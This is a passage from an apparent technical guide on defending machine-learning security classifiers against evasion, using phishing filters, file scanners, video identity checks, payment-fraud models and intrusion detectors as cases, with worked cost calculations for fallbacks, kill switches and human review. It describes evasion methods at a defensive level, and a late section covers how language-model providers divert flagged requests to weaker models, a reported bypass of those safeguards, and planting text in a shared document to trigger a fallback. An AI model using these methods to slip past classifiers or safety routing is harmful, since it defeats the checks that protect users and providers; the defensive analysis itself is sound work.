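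Google later reused the character encoder to find near-copies of a text. In *RETSim*, Zhang, Vallis and colleagues (2023) altered Wikipedia passages in 41 languages and searched for the originals. Their model ranked the right one first 97.7% of the time on average, compared with 53.8% for MinHash, an older method. During an incident, a tool like this could use one reported phishing email to find altered copies in other inboxes.

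RETVec is now mainly of historical interest. Google archived the public code in October 2025 and no longer maintains it, according to Google Research's *RETVec* page. By the end of 2024, Gmail had also added a large language model trained on phishing, malware and spam, according to Google's *Email scams surge over the holiday*.

### Files that two programs read differently

A scanner may interpret a file's contents differently from the program that later opens it. A ZIP archive, for example, has a list of its contents at the end and a label in front of each item. If the list and labels don't match, a scanner that relies on one may inspect different contents from those the recipient's software extracts. The malformed QR codes that phones could read but some email filters couldn't are another example.

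For documents and archives, a company can close the gap in four steps:

1. Identify the file type from the contents and compare it with the file's name.
2. Parse strictly, which means setting the file aside if its lengths disagree, entries repeat or data continue past the proper end.
3. Write a new file that contains only the parts the parser understood.
4. Classify the new file and deliver that same file.

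If the company scans the new file but delivers the original, the recipient's program may still find something that the scanner didn't.

Strict parsing also blocks legitimate files, because some old accounting software writes slightly malformed PDFs. Rebuilding a document breaks its digital signature and may remove macros that a finance team needs. A company can hold such files for a second check instead of rejecting them. A security product can't safely rewrite programs. In 2019 BlackBerry instead changed its parser so that manipulated features no longer affected the score.

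### Web pages that change after the screenshot

Visual phishing detectors judge a page by a single screenshot, which they often take about two seconds after opening the page. In *I can’t recognize (yet)* (2026), Yuan, Rado and colleagues tested what happens when the logo appears after the screenshot is taken.

Researchers collected 991 phishing pages in May 2025, and a leading detector, PhishIntention, recognised 125 of them. After discarding pages that didn't display properly offline, they had 24. They slowed the loading so that the screenshot showed the logo partly drawn or blurred, then ran four detectors on the screenshots. When a quarter of the logo or less was visible, all 24 pages got past PhishIntention and Phishpedia, which both match logos. About 70% got past PhishLLM, which uses a language model to identify the brand. Blurring was less effective, getting at most 62% of pages past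 PhishIntention and 50% past Phishpedia.

The fourth detector, VisualPhishNet, compares whole pages. It missed nine of the unaltered pages but only seven when the logo was hidden. This was partly luck, because without the logo it sometimes matched the page to the wrong brand and still flagged it as phishing. It missed half of the pages when the researchers combined both tricks and also applied them to background images. With only 24 pages, each changes a success rate by about four percentage points, but the drop from 24 detections to none is far too large to be chance.

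Criminals may already benefit from late loading. Yuan and colleagues re-examined the 100 evasive pages published by Apruzzese and colleagues and found several screenshots of pages that hadn't finished loading. They couldn't tell whether this alone let the pages evade detection, and a slow server would produce the same kind of screenshot as a deliberate delay.

People don't reliably notice the delay either. The researchers warned 247 people that phishers may tamper with loading, then showed them videos of slowed pages. Participants trusted the page in 72% of viewings. Even with the strongest combination of effects and a five-second delay, 57% did.

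A company can take a second screenshot at a random time, and only of unfamiliar pages that ask for a password. An attacker then can't set the delay to end just after a known deadline. This also costs less than waiting longer before every screenshot, which an attacker can counter by lengthening the delay. Suppose a company checks one link in each of 60 million emails a month, or about 23 a second. It needs about 46 browsers running at once with a two-second wait, and about 139 with a six-second wait. The longer wait also delays adding new phishing sites to a blocklist.

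Yuan and colleagues built a browser extension that takes a screenshot every second for five seconds and warns the user if a new logo appears. It warned the user on 23 of the 24 altered pages, and a crash in PhishIntention's logo matcher caused the one miss. The test included no genuine pages, so it doesn't show how often the extension would give false warnings on genuine sites whose logos load late. An attacker could also delay the logo until after the fifth screenshot.

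### Camera feeds in identity checks

Some banks ask new customers to film their face with a phone, then compare the video with an identity document. The bank wants to know whether the person is in front of the camera now, but its classifier receives only a stream of images. Two fraudsters in China exploited this limitation.

Better image analysis alone may not solve this, because the false images can be very good. The bank can also verify the capture device:

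1. The app records the video itself and refuses uploads from the photo gallery or from virtual cameras.
2. The phone's security hardware signs a statement that the app and operating system are unmodified. The bank's server checks the signature.
3. The server sends a new random number for each session, which the signed reply must include, so that an attacker can't reuse an old one.
4. The app asks for an unpredictable action, such as turning the head in a certain direction, to make a prepared recording less useful.

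The signature shows which device and app sent the video, but someone can point an unmodified phone at a screen showing a false face, so the bank still needs a classifier for signs of a screen or mask. Some honest customers will fail the device check because their phone is old or has a modified operating system, so the bank has to offer them another way to prove who they are.

Limiting repeated attempts helps even if the classifier doesn't improve. Suppose each false video has a 2% chance of passing and attempts are independent. With 50 tries, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%, compared with about 6% for three tries. The limit should apply to the device and the identity document as well as the account, or the attacker can open another account. Honest customers in poor light may need more than three tries, so the bank could send them to a member of staff after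 the third.

### Features that the customer controls

A payment classifier relies partly on information that customers supply or can influence. The tiny purchases in the illustrative campaign work because the feature counts only purchases, while the company wants to know whether an account has a history of real use. The company can change the feature to ignore purchases that are below a certain amount or were made in the past few days.

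The analyst's earlier test pushed 170 of 200 suspect payments and 6 of 200 honest ones over the threshold. If those rates hold across the whole category, the new calculation would block about 2,300 of the 2,700 frauds that now get through each day, saving about $230,000. It would also block about 1,500 honest payments a day, at a cost of about $30,000 if each lost customer costs $20. The estimate for honest payments is uncertain because it is based on only six blocked payments, and its 95% range is about 700 to 3,200 a day. Even at the top of that range, the change would save far more than it cost.

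The company can also check whether a payment's features are consistent with each other. In *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (November 2026), El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues use four kinds of rule for network connections, and these rules have close equivalents in payments.

| Kind of rule | Network connection | Payment, for illustration |
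|---|---|---|
| Permitted values | A duration can't be negative | The currency code must exist |
| Order | The largest packet is at least as big as the average one | A refund can't exceed the purchase |
| Condition | Flags that belong to one protocol are zero under any other | A guest checkout has no account age |
| Derived value | The range of packet sizes equals the largest minus the smallest | The total equals items plus tax and delivery |

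A value that breaks one of these rules is wrong, whoever sent it. Other mismatches are only suspicious. If a card is from one country and the phone is set to another country's time, the cause could be fraud, or the customer could be on holiday, so the company should treat such mismatches as evidence, not as grounds for rejection. Where possible, it should calculate derived values on its own servers and ignore the values the customer sends.

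### How much do realistic rules weaken an attack?

El-Mahmoud and colleagues also tested how such rules affect attacks on an intrusion detector, a classifier that detects hostile network traffic. They used two standard methods that change features along the model's gradient. FGSM takes one step, and PGD takes several smaller ones. Each attack could move a feature by up to a tenth of its range. The researchers then repaired the altered features to obey the rules. FGSM's success rate fell from 63.7% to 51.5%, and PGD's from 74.6% to 58.8%.

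These numbers measure how far realistic constraints weaken an attack, not the share of attacks that a validation check would stop. A real attacker sends packets, and the detector's software calculates the features from them, so the largest packet can never be smaller than the average. A check for that contradiction would find nothing in real traffic, although a similar check can catch false values in a payment form that the customer fills in.

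More than half of the attacks still worked after the repair, even though the attack methods hadn't taken the rules into account. An attacker who searched only among permitted values would probably do better. But obeying the rules doesn't prove that anyone could produce the traffic, and *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* (2026) says the same of its own similar constraints. Changing a real packet to adjust one feature often changes others too, which *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026) gives as a reason why attacks on features alone overestimate what real attackers can achieve.

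*Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) reports that saving one attack's traffic to a file and reading it back was enough to weaken the attack. The study covers only one family of attacks and warns that later ones may survive this process. A company that reads about a high evasion rate should therefore check whether the researchers altered real traffic or only a table of numbers.

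### Why validation can go live first

A company can often release a validation rule within hours. A new model takes longer because it needs correctly labelled attacks, which may arrive weeks later, and then training and tests on every kind of traffic. A rule that removes soft hyphens, for example, needs no labels, and engineers can read the whole change. They can run yesterday's messages through the filter with and without the rule, then read a sample of the messages whose decisions differ. If the rule blocks few additional legitimate messages, they can switch it on for a small share of traffic and then for the rest.

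The existing model was trained on inputs without the rule, so its scores may shift on unexpected inputs. The payments company should rescore stored payments from all categories before it changes how it counts purchases, and count them the same way when it next trains a model. It also needs a way to switch the rule off quickly. Cloudflare's outage began with a configuration file, and a parser that crashes on an unusual email can likewise stop mail delivery. Rules that may delay honest customers, such as strict parsing, are safer if they run in log-only mode for the first few hours.

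Stripping soft hyphens works even if the attacker knows about it, unlike the secret preprocessing in Gmail's file router, but it stops only that trick. The attacker can switch to zero-size letters, then to text inside an image, then to a delayed page, and each needs its own fix. The invisible-character campaign continued after its senders had largely stopped using the characters. Validation also can't help when the classifier already receives exactly what the victim sees, such as a plain, well-spelt fraudulent email that the model scores as harmless.

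## Shifting traffic to fallback models and extra checks

When cleaning the inputs doesn't stop an evasion, or the new rule isn't ready, the company can move some decisions from the classifier to a fallback, which can be another model, a rule, an extra check or a person. A fallback prepared in advance can start within minutes and limit losses while engineers train a new model.

### Choosing a fallback

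| Fallback | What speaks for it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier version of the model | It is ready at once, and staff know how it behaves | It often has the same gap |
| Model with different inputs | The attacker has to fool it separately | It costs money to maintain and may be less accurate on ordinary traffic |
| Ensemble (several models that decide together) | Fooling one model may not be enough | Models that share inputs tend to fail together |
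| Hand-written rules | Analysts can write one in hours and see exactly what it does | Attackers may work out the rule and avoid it |
| Stricter threshold | Staff change a single setting | It misses attacks that score as clearly legitimate |
| Extra authentication | A thief with a card number may not have the cardholder's phone | Some honest customers give up |
| Delay before the action takes effect | Evidence may arrive before the goods leave | Honest customers wait too |

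A stricter threshold helps only if the attacks score just below the old one. If the company blocks payments that score above 0.8 and the campaign's payments score about 0.1, lowering the cut-off to 0.6 would block more honest customers and none of the campaign's payments. How much a delay helps depends on what the company can learn in the meantime. Few chargebacks arrive within a day, but an analyst may find in that time that 40 orders are going to the same address.

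The earlier version of the model is the most convenient fallback because it is already available. It works well when a new release introduces a fault, but it is often a poor choice against evasion because attacks transfer between similar models. In the illustrative payments campaign, an earlier version that counts the tiny purchases in the same way would probably make the same mistake. The earlier version can help if the latest release created the weakness, for instance by adding the feature that the attackers exploit.

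The company can check this in an hour by scoring known frauds with each candidate. Suppose it uses the 270 early chargebacks from one day of the campaign, all of which the current model let through. The earlier version blocks 27, or 10%. A simpler model that uses only the device and delivery address blocks 189, or 70%. The company should also run both models on legitimate payments, because a model that blocked everything would catch all 270 frauds. It should exclude frauds that analysts found through unusual device settings, because they would make the simpler model look more effective than it is.

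### Ensembles and randomised classifiers

Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020) write in *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* that combining unrelated kinds of input is likely to make an attack harder to build. They had full access to deployed Microsoft systems with millions of users, and found that the weaknesses often lay in the ordinary code that combined the outputs of several models.

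The payments company could make such a mistake by averaging the two models' scores. If the main model scores a fraudulent payment at 0.02 and the device model scores it at 0.90, the average is 0.46, so the payment falls below a blocking threshold of 0.5 and goes through. Blocking whatever either model flags would stop about 73% of the campaign, made up of the 10% that the main model already blocks and 70% of the rest. However, it would also combine the two models' false positives.

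Some ensembles also choose their members at random, so that an attacker can't study a fixed target. Memarzadehsaghezi, Madani and colleagues (2026) tested one such method, RESSAP, in *Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors*. It starts from an existing classifier and measures each feature's importance (how much shuffling its values lowers accuracy) and robustness (how little accuracy changes with a little added noise). RESSAP ranks the features by importance, by robustness and by the sum of the two, then trains ten models on top-ranked features from these lists, with noise added to the training data. For each input, it picks about three of the ten models at random and adds up their probabilities.

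The attacker in the experiment saw only the predicted label and searched for the smallest change that would flip it.

| Classifier | Accuracy on unaltered data | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original single model | 94.2% | 100% |
| RESSAP | 96.5% | 32.5% |
| RESSAP without random choice of models | 96.5% | 35.6% |
| RESSAP without added noise | 97.2% | 36.8% |
| RESSAP without feature selection | 91.7% | 51.5% |

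Choosing the features well mattered far more than the random choice, which accounts for only three percentage points. Fooling RESSAP also took more queries than fooling the original model in 78% of cases.

The test was very small, with only 600 artificial records of ten features each. A record's label depended only on whether its distance from zero was above the median. Memarzadehsaghezi and colleagues acknowledge that they used no real data and did not compare RESSAP with any rival defence. The ten models also vary less than they could. A model that uses a ranking's top five features includes all the features of a model that uses the top three, so an attack that exploits the top feature may affect both.

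Combining several models in an ensemble doesn't by itself make a classifier robust. Memarzadehsaghezi and colleagues cite earlier work in which random forests and boosted trees, two common ensembles, were highly vulnerable to evasion. They also describe a malware detector by Smutz and Stavrou that returns "uncertain" when its members disagree. A company could send files marked "uncertain" to a fallback.

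Choosing models at random can even help an attacker who keeps trying. Suppose a fraudulent payment would get past 30% of the possible combinations of models. If the company chooses a new combination for each attempt, the payment's chance of passing at least once in three attempts is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. The company can prevent this by using a secret key to tie the choice to the card, so that the same models always check repeated payments from that card.

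### Which payments to divert

A fallback is worthwhile for any group of payments in which it prevents more loss than it causes. Let q be the share of the group that is fraudulent, s the share of those frauds that the fallback stops, and L the loss from each. Let a be the share of honest customers who give up, and c the cost of each one who does. The fallback pays when

$$q\,s\,L > (1-q)\,a\,c$$

Suppose the company can text a one-time code to the cardholder. The code stops 90% of the campaign's fraudulent payments, but 5% of legitimate customers give up, which costs the company $5 each. If each fraud costs $100, the code saves money wherever more than about 0.28% of payments are fraudulent. During the campaign, fraud makes up about 5% of approved payments in the affected category and 0.05% across the company, so the code saves money in that category but would lose money if required for every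 payment.

| Illustrative daily figures | Payments with the unusual device settings | Affected category | All traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate payments checked | 250 | 50,000 | 10,000,000 |
| Customers who give up | about 13 | 2,500 | 500,000 |
| Cost at $5 each | about $60 | $12,500 | $2,500,000 |
| Frauds stopped | 2,025 | 2,430 | at most 4,230 |
| Loss prevented at $100 each | $202,500 | $243,000 | at most $423,000 |

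Checking all traffic would cost about six times what it could save. That saving is an upper limit, because ordinary frauds outside the campaign may be harder to stop with a code.

Checking only the payments that match the device fingerprint costs almost nothing and prevents most of the loss. Extending the check to the whole category is still worth doing, because it prevents another $40,500 in losses for about $12,400. It would also cover the attackers' payments if they changed devices, which they could do within hours.

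The $5 is a guess, but the check would pay for itself in this category as long as each lost customer cost less than $97. A probability of attack just over 5% is enough to justify the check, because $12,500 is about 5% of $243,000. In the earlier triage example, the estimated probability reached 8% after the first check, so the company could have switched on the code then.

### Failing open and failing closed

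Sometimes neither the classifier nor its fallback can give an answer. The system must then either let inputs through (fail open) or block them (fail closed), and each choice harms different people.

| System | Who bears the errors if it fails open | Who bears them if it fails closed |
|---|---|---|
| Payments | Cardholders, then the merchant or bank that absorbs the chargeback | Honest customers, and merchants who lose sales |
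| Email filter | Recipients of the fraud | Senders and recipients of delayed mail |
| Malware scanner | The owner of the computer and others on its network | Staff who can't open their files |
| Content moderation | People who see or appear in harmful posts | Users whose posts don't appear |

If the payments company loses its classifier for an hour on an ordinary day and fails open, about 333 frauds that the classifier would have blocked go through, at a cost of $33,000. If it fails closed, it turns away about 417,000 honest payments, which would cost $2.1 million even at $5 each. Failing open is much cheaper unless criminals notice and push through more than about 20,000 extra frauds in that hour, which organised groups might manage if the outage were public. A company can also apply different rules to different payments, for example by letting small purchases through and holding large transfers.

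Cloudflare's bot classifier now first tries its last good data file, an approach Cloudflare calls "fail stale". It fails open only if that file is missing, because the company considers unscored traffic better than an outage. Keeping the old file works well for a fault, but it doesn't close the gap that attackers exploit in an evasion incident.

PayPal has a system that filters out fraudulent direct debits before they reach the banks. In August 2025 it was completely or largely disrupted, according to a Süddeutsche Zeitung report described in Business Recorder's *German banks halted 10 billion euros in PayPal payments on fraud concerns*, and PayPal sent unvetted debits to the banks. Banks in Germany then flagged millions of suspicious debits and blocked PayPal payments. Süddeutsche Zeitung put the blocked payments above €10 billion, while a banking source told Reuters only that the total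 was between hundreds of millions and billions.

The banks failed closed in response to PayPal's side failing open. Online merchants, who had not caused the problem, had to wait for their money, as TechRadar's *PayPal glitch triggers chaos as European banks freeze ‘billions’ in transactions* reports. A company that plans to fail open should therefore ask how its partners will respond when they notice, and warn them early.

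### Kill switches and untested fallbacks

During an incident, a kill switch can disable a new validation rule that is blocking honest customers, or take a compromised model out of use and send its traffic to the fallback. Because the switch acts everywhere at once, a mistake in it also has an immediate effect everywhere.

On 5 December 2025, Cloudflare engineers were gradually enlarging the memory that the company's firewall uses to inspect web requests, to protect customers from a newly disclosed software flaw. An internal testing tool couldn't handle the larger size, so they turned it off with a kill switch, which took effect across the whole network within seconds. They followed the standard procedure, and the switch had worked in earlier incidents, but nobody had used it on a rule that ran a second set of rules. The older proxy software skipped the rule as intended, then crashed when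 it looked for the results the rule would have produced.

According to Cloudflare (2025), the failure lasted 25 minutes and affected customers who accounted for about 28% of its web traffic. The bug had gone unnoticed for years. A company should therefore test its kill switch on every type of model and rule it may have to turn off, starting with a small share of traffic.

The same problem affects fallbacks in general. *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems* (2019), an article from Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, says Amazon almost never uses them in its distributed systems. A fallback that seldom runs can hide a bug for years, and the article warns that by then the engineers who wrote the fallback will probably have forgotten how it works. The fallback may also make the original problem worse.

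For those reasons, the payments company could keep its fallback in use by sending a random 1% of the category's payments through the one-time code every day. About 25 of those 500 customers would give up, at a cost of $125. The company would learn whether the messages arrive, and it could update the 5% abandonment rate in its cost calculation.

Tests should cover every route a request can take. In *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, a guide for software developers, Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) of Anthropic point out that retry buttons often build their own requests and leave out the fallback settings. They also recommend recording which model answered. If a payments company logs every decision under the main classifier's name, it will credit that classifier with frauds that the text-message check stopped.

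The company should also test the fallback's capacity. The affected category averages 37 payments a minute, and the whole company averages about 6,900. A fallback that can handle 500 a minute is ample for the category, even at busy times, but would be overloaded if somebody switched all traffic to it. The company should decide beforehand what happens to payments the fallback can't handle. In Anthropic's service, a flagged request fails closed if the fallback model is overloaded or has reached its rate limit.

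Staff must also be able to reach the controls. Cloudflare protects its internal tools with its own products, so an outage could lock engineers out of the systems they needed to repair. It has since built backup access for 18 key services, and more than 200 people practised using it on 7 April 2026.

### Language-model services that switch models

AI companies also reroute live traffic, but for a different reason. The payments company diverts traffic because its classifier no longer recognises fraud. A language-model provider uses a classifier to spot dangerous requests and deliberately sends them to a model that is less capable of helping with them.

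OpenAI used fallback routing for GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that it treated as highly capable in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains that automated monitors looked for suspicious activity and rerouted high-risk traffic to the older GPT-5.2. OpenAI acknowledged that security professionals and people doing unrelated work might be rerouted by mistake. It expected the measure to affect "a very small portion of traffic" but published no false positive rate. Users could report an error or verify their identity to regain access.

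The checks at first applied to whole accounts, but OpenAI planned to judge individual requests in most cases. That change resembles the payments company's choice of a slice of traffic, since a flag on one request would no longer affect a customer's other requests. The arrangement has since ended. By June 2026, OpenAI had withdrawn both models from its Codex tool for ChatGPT subscribers, and KenkoGeek (2026), a user of its developer forum, was asking for the newer one back.

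For its current specialist models, OpenAI's API returns an error or temporarily suspends access instead of switching to another model. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* says a suspension can cover a customer's entire organisation unless the customer labels its individual users. If it does, OpenAI may suspend only the user concerned, after warnings and human review.

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it blocked nearly all biology requests and sent them to a weaker model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company knew this would produce many false positives and preferred them to the risk of helping someone build a biological weapon. At launch, Anthropic said the fallback triggered in under 5% of sessions, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*. That figure includes requests the classifier was right to flag,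 so it doesn't measure false positives alone.

For some professions the rate was evidently much higher. SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* quotes an IBM security researcher as saying that the model rejected even "innocuous tasks like reading a blog post". After Amazon researchers reported a way around the safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic acknowledges in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the new classifier also flagged harmless coding requests more often.

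In August, Anthropic rewrote the rules for what the biology classifier should flag and retrained it on new data made from those rules. In the company's own tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. So the broad diversion at the start gave the company time to build a narrower one, but it disadvantaged legitimate users for about two months.

It is hard to measure how much those users lost. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that on a benchmark called Agents' Last Exam, the pass rate was 22.8% for tasks that Fable 5 answered itself and 17.6% for tasks that went to the fallback. The two sets contained different tasks, so some of the gap may come from differences in difficulty.

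### Attackers who trigger the fallback

If unusual inputs trigger a fallback, an attacker can send them on purpose, for example to overload it. Suppose bots submit 600 worthless payments a minute with the suspicious device settings, and the fallback can handle 500. If the overflow passes unchecked, fraudulent payments can get through with it. If the company blocks the overflow, honest customers with those settings can't pay, which may be what an extortionist wants. The company also has to pay for the text messages that the flood triggers.

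Limits on each card and device make such a flood more expensive. Evtimov and colleagues found that even attackers who knew every detail of a system seldom succeeded on the first attempt. They recommend that a system stop answering after several bad inputs. Eykholt and colleagues suggest tighter rate limits and more sensitive detection for a while after an alert, because slowing an attacker gives the defender time to respond. The company can also reserve part of the fallback's capacity for established customers.

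An attacker may also want the fallback because it is easier to fool. If payments with a missing device record go to three old hand-written rules, criminals will soon learn to leave out the device record. The company should test the fallback against the campaign and keep the main classifier's blocks in force, so that diverting a payment never removes a check. A language-model provider faces less of this danger because an attacker who triggers the fallback gets a less capable model. That model still needs its own safeguards, and Anthropic's fallbacks have them.

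Text the user didn't write can also trigger a fallback. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that its classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, and that after a fallback the conversation stays on the weaker model unless the user switches back. In principle, someone could move a colleague's conversation to the weaker model by planting suspicious text in a shared document.

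Visible fallbacks also tell attackers when a classifier has caught them, so they can adjust and try again. Anthropic originally planned to limit Fable 5's help with some AI research without telling the user. The programmer Simon Willison reported that it apologised after an outcry and made those fallbacks visible. Anthropic has since made probing more expensive to disrupt coordinated attacks. In June 2026 it didn't charge for requests it blocked before any output, but it now does in biology and two other areas. It chose the areas where its false positive rates were lowest, which limits how often honest users are charged for wrongly blocked requests.

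### When to end the diversion

The cost calculation also shows when to stop requiring the one-time code. The code costs $12,500 a day in the affected category and saves $90 for each fraud that would otherwise get through, so it breaks even at about 139 such frauds a day. Normally about ten a day get through without it, so the code isn't worth keeping permanently.

Other repairs bring that point closer. If the company changes how it counts tiny purchases and this blocks 2,300 of the campaign's 2,700 successful frauds, about 400 remain. The code then saves about $36,000 a day, which is still more than it costs. Once a retrained model reduces the 400 to fewer than 139, the company can stop requiring the code for the whole category and require it only for payments that match the fingerprint.

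If fraud falls while the code is on, the attackers may have left, or they may be waiting for the company to remove it. The company can find out which by exempting a random 2% of the category's payments from the code. If the campaign continues, about 54 of its frauds will get through each day among the exempted payments, costing about $4,900 more than if the code had covered them. Since 10% of chargebacks arrive within a week, each day's exempted payments would then produce about five early chargebacks, compared with almost none if the attackers had left. Attackers who gave up when they met the code won't appear in this sample, so the company should also remove the code from a tenth of the category's payments, then half, then all, and restore it if early chargebacks rise.

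## Sending cases to human review

A human reviewer can do things that a text message can't, such as phone the cardholder or notice that a login page has the wrong address. But human review is slow and expensive. Suppose the payments company has 50 reviewers who each handle 40 cases a day, at $6 a case. Together they can review 2,000 of its 10 million daily payments.

### Chow's rule

The standard rule for choosing cases comes from C. K. Chow, whose work on it *Answer or Abstain* (2026) dates to 1957 and 1970. A classifier should abstain, and refer the case to a person, when the expected cost of deciding automatically exceeds the cost of review. In the simplest version, any mistake costs 1 and a review costs c. If p is the probability of fraud, the better automatic decision is wrong with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is smaller, so the company should refer the case when

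$$c \le p \le 1-c$$

If a review costs a fifth as much as a mistake, people should review cases whose probability of fraud, p, is between 20% and 80%. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that a company needn't know p exactly. Once it knows that p is above 80%, the decision is the same whether p is 88% or 96%.

Suppose a payments company loses $100 when it misses a fraud and $20 when it wrongly blocks a customer, and a human review costs $6. If a payment has probability p of being fraudulent, approving it has an expected cost of $100p and blocking it has an expected cost of $20(1 − p). Both exceed the cost of review when p is between 6% and 70%.

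Those limits assume that reviewers never err. If they miss 15% of frauds and refuse 3% of honest payments, their mistakes add to the cost of review, and the range shrinks to between about 8% and 39%. Above 39%, blocking the payment without review is cheaper because a reviewer may let a fraud through. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a version of the rule in which the cost of review can vary from case to case. For example, a dispute in a language that only three reviewers read may cost more than $6 to review.

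### Confident mistakes

Chow's rule is optimal only if the probabilities it uses are correct, and *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) says they cannot be known exactly in practice. Ordinary errors in them may average out, but an attacker looks for inputs that the classifier gets wrong with high confidence.

Suppose the classifier gives the campaign's payments a 1% probability of fraud. The expected loss from approving one appears to be $1, which is less than the cost of a review, so no person sees it. Widening the range of scores sent to review to include these payments would overwhelm the reviewers. If one payment in 50 scores 1% or more, they would receive 200,000 cases a day.

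The rule still works if the company takes p from evidence that the attackers haven't manipulated. Of the approved payments that match the campaign's unusual device settings, 90% are fraudulent. That is too high for a review to be worthwhile, and requiring the one-time code costs less than blocking the payments. Payments that match only some of the settings might have a 20% chance of being fraudulent, which makes them good cases for human review.

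Attackers can also target the step that decides who handles a case. *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (2025) presents attacks that significantly worsened the decisions of existing systems, along with a more robust method.

### Conformal rejection of malware

Malware researchers have tried to catch a classifier's confident mistakes by measuring how typical a file is of its assigned class. The Transcend system does this with tools from conformal prediction, a branch of statistics that measures how well a new example fits with earlier ones. Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues (2020) developed its successor, Transcendent, in *Transcending Transcend*. Transcendent is one of the two drift detectors in the malware experiments described earlier.

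Both systems first give each file a nonconformity score, which is higher the less the file resembles a class. They then calculate a p-value:

$$p = \frac{\text{past files of the predicted class with an equal or higher score}}{\text{all past files of that class}}$$

Suppose the classifier is a random forest, in which many decision trees vote. For the class "harmless", the nonconformity score can be the share of trees that vote "malware". A new file gets 20 malware votes out of 100, so the classifier labels it harmless by a wide margin. But only 40 of 1,000 past harmless files received 20 or more malware votes, so the p-value is 0.04. If the threshold for harmless files is 0.05, the system rejects the prediction and quarantines the file for an expert to review.

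Each class has its own threshold. An engineer chooses it by comparing the p-values of past correct and incorrect predictions and looking for a value that separates the two groups. If the groups overlap heavily, the nonconformity score is a poor choice for that classifier.

Conformal prediction guarantees a certain accuracy as long as new examples resemble the old ones. Transcend and Transcendent treat a very low p-value as a sign that new examples no longer resemble the old ones. Barbero and colleagues found that Transcendent did better than earlier rejection methods on software from 2014 to 2019. It also needs much less computation than Transcend, which made the approach practical.

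The method doesn't catch every confident mistake. If an attacker alters a file until no tree votes "malware", the file's p-value is 1 and it never reaches quarantine. This fits the earlier experiments, in which Transcendent was less likely to flag files that large alterations had moved far onto the harmless side.

Rejection also lowers coverage, the share of predictions that the system accepts. *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (2025) notes that rejected files are natural candidates for expert labelling, so reviewing them can also help with retraining. *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage* (2026) lists several newer methods, including Dream, which explains drift in Android malware in terms of behaviour and helps the classifier adapt to it.

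### Matching cases to reviewers

Reviewers have different strengths. Suppose Ana decides 95% of scam cases and 90% of stolen-account cases correctly, while Ben gets 60% and 88% right. Ana is better at both, but she can't take every case. If there is one case of each kind and each reviewer takes one, giving Ana the scam and Ben the stolen account produces 1.83 correct decisions on average, compared with 1.50 the other way round.

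Learning to defer means training a system to assign cases to reviewers. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) describes one such system, DeCCaF, developed mostly by researchers at Feedzai, a fraud-detection company. One model estimates the probability of fraud, and a second estimates how likely each reviewer is to judge a given case correctly. A solver then assigns cases in batches, within each person's daily limit. Training the second model requires only one reviewer's decision on each past case, which is all most companies have.

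The test used a million artificial bank account applications, modelled on real ones, of which 1.1% were fraudulent. An alert model flagged suspicious ones, and DeCCaF divided these among a classifier and nine simulated analysts. In one of the six scenarios, a false alarm cost 5.7% as much as a missed fraud. The table gives the average cost per 100 alerts, counting each missed fraud as 1.

| Who decides | Cost per 100 alerts |
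|---|---|
| Nobody: refuse every flagged application | 4.8 |
| The classifier alone | 4.6 |
| Classifier and analysts, assigned at random | 4.0 |
| An earlier learning-to-defer method | 3.6 |
| DeCCaF | 3.4 |

About half of the gain came from involving the analysts, and the other half from choosing which analyst saw each case. DeCCaF was significantly better than the earlier method in five of the six scenarios. In the sixth, it couldn't predict which analysts would be right and did about as well as random assignment. The analysts were simulated by formulas with programmed error rates, so the experiment shows that the method can exploit differences between reviewers, but not how large those differences are among real people.

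Some other methods train the classifier to do well only on the cases it will keep. Alves and colleagues advise against this because the classifier would then be weak on the cases it must take over when staff are absent. The same problem would arise if an attack overloaded the reviewers. Alves and colleagues also warn that the best analysts may get the hardest cases and so appear to perform worse. Giving every analyst some randomly chosen cases allows a fair comparison.

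### When reviewers can't keep up

Suppose the incident raises the number of referred cases to 2,500 a day. The fifty reviewers still handle 2,000, so the backlog grows by 500 a day. After ten days it reaches 5,000 cases, and a new case waits two and a half days. The company would need 63 reviewers to keep up, and 75 to clear that backlog within another ten days.

Specialised queues can make the wait much longer. *QUEST* (2021), which describes how Facebook simulated its moderation queues, gives the example of a queue for hate speech in one market. If the payments company split its staff into five teams of ten and all 500 extra cases went to one team, that team would receive 900 cases a day and handle 400. After ten days, a new case sent to that team would wait twelve and a half days, while the other four teams would have no backlog.

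A review decision is of little use after the goods have shipped. Suppose the company releases a held payment if nobody has reviewed it within a day. If reviewers take cases in the order they arrive, the backlog levels off at 2,000 cases after four days. From then on, 500 payments a day go through unreviewed, and the reviewed ones have waited nearly a full day.

The company could instead review the payments with the highest expected loss first, where expected loss is the probability of fraud multiplied by the amount. A $2,000 payment with an 8% chance of fraud would then come before a $100 payment with a 35% chance. To compare the two orders, suppose that all payments are for $100 and that reviewers recognise every fraud. Each day there are 500 cases with a 35% chance of fraud, 1,500 with 15% and 500 with 8%, or 440 frauds in all.

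| Illustrative order of review | Frauds caught | Frauds missed | Daily loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | 352 | 88 | $8,800 |
| Highest expected loss first | 400 | 40 | $4,000 |
| 1,800 by expected loss, 200 at random from the rest | 390 | 50 | $5,000 |

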